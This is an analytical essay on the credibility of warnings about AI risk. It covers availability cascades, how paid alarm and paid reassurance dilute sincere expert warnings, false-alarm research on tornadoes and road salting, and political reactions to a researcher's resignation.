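In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, a process they call an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a danger is in the news, examples come to mind easily, so the danger seems more likely. People then talk about it more, which makes it seem more likely still.

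Cascades arise partly because people learn from each other, which can mislead them even if they all reason sensibly. For example, suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning. They start with no opinion, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Each also sees what everyone before them decided, and follows their own clue if the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced.

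If the first two people believe the warning, a third whose clue points the other way should still believe it, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same, so a million believers represent only two clues. If the first two disagree, the process in effect starts again. If each clue is right 70% of the time, two in a row are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so the crowd ends up wrong in 9 ÷ (49 + 9), or about 16%, of cases. If the million people had pooled their clues instead, they would almost never be wrong.

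The other part comes from people protecting their reputations by repeating what the people around them seem to believe, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can stay within one group. A safety researcher might hesitate to tell worried colleagues that the danger is small, and an AI founder might hesitate to tell enthusiastic investors that it is large.

The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development shows how counting signatures can give a misleading picture of what signers believe. More than 50,000 people signed the letter within two months of its publication by the Future of Life Institute. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signers, and heard from 37. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter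 warned about. One signer, Rice University computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed mainly to get the attention of developers, governments and the public.

The signers who replied may not represent the rest, but they all thought AI development was moving too fast. The letter was therefore good evidence that many experts were worried, but not that they expected extinction.

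Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and say their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. Environmental groups publicise disasters to win support for tighter rules, and companies publicise enormous court awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. ControlAI's videos about superintelligence and Build American AI's paid posts about investment could both be used to win support for policies in this way.

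A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein think campaigns to spread warnings often do good by getting people to discuss problems they have long ignored. To limit the harm from false warnings, they propose protecting civil servants from sudden public pressure and giving the public easy access to a database of scientific information about risks. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes some such information in its reports on how well AI models can hack.

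### How paid alarm weakens sincere warnings

People come across paid and sincere warnings in the same feed, often without knowing which is which. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. An expert gives a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the expert's warning raises the listener's belief to:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 25%

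A promoter who earns money from alarm warns 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, so the warning leaves the listener's belief in the danger at 10%.

Now suppose half of the speakers are promoters and the listener can't tell them from the experts. A warning is still 90% likely if the danger is real, but the chance of a warning when there is no danger is now 60%, halfway between the experts' 30% and the promoters' 90%. The listener's belief rises only to 0.09 ÷ 0.63 = 14%. The experts' warnings have lost most of their effect, even though the experts are as reliable as before.

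Paid reassurance weakens sincere reassurance in the same way. If the expert says there is no danger whenever they don't give a warning, they reassure people 10% of the time when the danger is real and 70% when it isn't. A promoter of reassurance, perhaps paid by a company that sells AI, says there is no danger 90% of the time, whether or not the danger is real.

| Speaker | Belief in the danger after a warning | Belief in the danger after reassurance |
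|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25% | 1.6% |
| Paid promoter of that message | 10% | 10% |
| Equally likely to be either | 14% | 6.5% |

How much a warning raises a listener's belief depends on the share of promoters among the speakers that listener hears, which may be much larger than their share of all speakers. If promoters give nine in ten of the opinions in someone's feed, a warning raises belief only to 11%.

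Hearing more warnings can partly make up for not knowing whether a speaker is an expert. If a warning from an expert triples a listener's odds that the danger is real, and a warning from an unknown speaker multiplies those odds by 1.5, then about three warnings from unknown speakers match one from an expert. This works only if the speakers reach their conclusions independently, which they don't do in a cascade.

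Paid alarm may also discourage experts from speaking. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that sensationalist media reports about AI and extinction deterred some academics from studying the subject, but they didn't measure how many. If half of the experts in the example stopped speaking, promoters would make up two-thirds of the speakers, and a warning would raise the listener's belief to only 12.5%.

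Experts can restore some of the effect of their warnings by giving up something valuable, such as a well-paid job, because the sacrifice suggests they are sincere. This is one reason to take the resignations of Leike, Sharma and Coxon more seriously than an anonymous video making the same claims, although sincere people can still be wrong.

### The false-alarm effect

Warnings may also lose their effect when earlier ones don't come true. Most research on this false-alarm effect concerns the weather, because forecasters issue many warnings and people soon learn whether they were right.

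About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. When the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The analysis allowed for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. But the study was observational, so other differences between the areas could explain part of the result.

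In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) describe an experiment in which students played the manager of a road maintenance company on 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers controlled the rate of false alarms by varying how high the chance of freezing had to be before a computer recommended salt. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the detailed results for 354 participants.

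| Chance of freezing needed for a warning | Share of warnings that were false alarms | Freezing nights with no warning (out of 18) | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares participants' choices with those of people who received no advice, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but people ignored the advice with the fewest false alarms, perhaps because it missed 11 freezing nights. Small changes in the false-alarm rate did not significantly affect decisions or compliance.

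Telling participants the chance of freezing helped more. When the computer recommended salt at a 20% or higher chance of freezing, showing participants the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. It also cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no sign that false alarms about tornadoes made people complacent. The researchers surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and checked the tornado warning record for each person's county. On average, 87% to 88% of the warnings had been false alarms. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action, and it was unrelated to their own estimates of how common false alarms were. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to protect themselves.

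These findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they had done, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries. An earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues review, found that the county's actual false-alarm rate did predict protective action, even though people's estimates of it were wrong. False alarms probably do some harm, but a few failed warnings don't seem to make most people ignore later ones.

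The effect could be stronger for AI. Tornado warnings come from one agency, so people can judge them by its record. Warnings about AI come from thousands of people, and a careful researcher may lose credibility because of a YouTuber's failed prediction.

Even a good warning system will produce many false alarms if the danger is serious enough. In the experiment, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20% ($1,000 ÷ $5,000), and 64% of the warnings from the computer that followed this rule were false alarms. If a precaution against an AI disaster costs 1% of the damage it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 1%. At a probability of 2%, 98 out of 100 warnings would be false alarms, but acting on all of them would still be right.

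### When an AI warning has failed

The US weather agency counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if the tornado comes at a different time or place than predicted. By that standard, a warning that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by 2030 would be a false alarm if those jobs disappeared in 2032, though most people who lost them would probably disagree.

Critics sometimes declare a warning false before its date has arrived. In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained about extreme predictions that "haven't come to fruition" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*). In support, the article cites US unemployment of 4.3% and a survey of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI. But Amodei had predicted in May 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within one to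 five years, so even the earliest date in that range was still a month away when Lehane spoke.

Lehane also criticised people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beachside home. A promise that AI will cure most diseases by 2035 also can't be called a failure in 2026, because its deadline hasn't passed.

Precautions make it harder to judge whether a warning was right. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI's warning about encryption may lead enough organisations to replace the vulnerable systems before anyone attacks them. The public would then see years of expense and no disaster, just as it would if the danger had never existed.

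Suppose a listener thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the chance of disaster is 30% without precautions and 3% with them. If it isn't, there is no danger. When no disaster follows, the listener's belief in the warning should fall to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1) = 41% if nobody took precautions, but only to 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 1) = 49% if people did.

Anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen can claim that precautions prevented it. The claim is more believable if there is independent evidence of the danger. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed the encryption weaknesses, so the warning about them was sound even if no attack ever comes. A campaigner who claimed that a video had saved the world from rogue AI would need similar evidence.

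### Discounting a warning because of who gives it

Officials and rival companies often respond to a warning by questioning the motives of the people who gave it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has done this repeatedly. By August 2025 he was arguing that people were still in control of AI, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*.

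That November, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion in funding for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors. Sacks argued that this "propaganda money" had changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

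The donors' money has probably increased the number of people who warn about extinction. But the $1 billion went to efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research as well as publicity. The poll also doesn't show that the money caused the gap between the two countries, since Chinese state-aligned media hardly discuss AI's risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers that billionaires talk about. He added that wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

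After Coxon resigned, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic." CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he considered fears about AI overblown and left safety to the companies. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

If somebody orchestrated Coxon's resignation, it would be much weaker evidence of his sincerity. Messages planning the announcement, or a promise to make up the salary he lost, would support the accusation. The size of the response doesn't support it, because a large response can build without anyone planning it. A company preparing to sell shares takes a risk when it endorses a former employee who calls it irresponsible, which makes Amodei's agreement with Coxon less suspicious.

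Sacks also has a possible motive, because strict regulation can cost technology investors money. Lehane works for a technology company, and he wanted others to tone down their warnings shortly after a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Such attacks are a good reason to speak carefully, but they are not evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

A critic can dismiss a warning from an executive as advertising, from a campaigner as serving donors, and from a researcher who resigns as part of a plot. A critic who would find no speaker credible has stopped using warnings as evidence. It would be fairer for critics to say in advance whose warning they would accept, or which test result would change their minds.

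### Warnings that led to action

Politicians took up Coxon's warning within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three US senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill. Earlier resignations hadn't led senators to back a bill, though backing one is much easier than passing it.

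Trump's first reaction was hostile. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But Bloomberg reported on 19 November that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

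Coxon's warning may have contributed to this partial shift, but public opinion, the incidents at OpenAI and talks with China may have too. Trump's change of tone shows that an official's early dismissal of a warning doesn't always last.

Warnings about specific flaws have led to more concrete action than warnings about extinction. For example, Project Glasswing's members repaired software, and Anthropic and OpenAI decided to switch to newer encryption sooner. In both cases the people responsible could check the problem and knew how to fix it, neither of which is true for warnings about extinction.

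A warning can have some effect even when its demands are not met. No six-month pause followed the 2023 letter, but the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had mostly wanted attention, and they got it. One of them, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter had also given companies "some cover" for being cautious, but he admitted that it was impossible to know whether they had slowed down.
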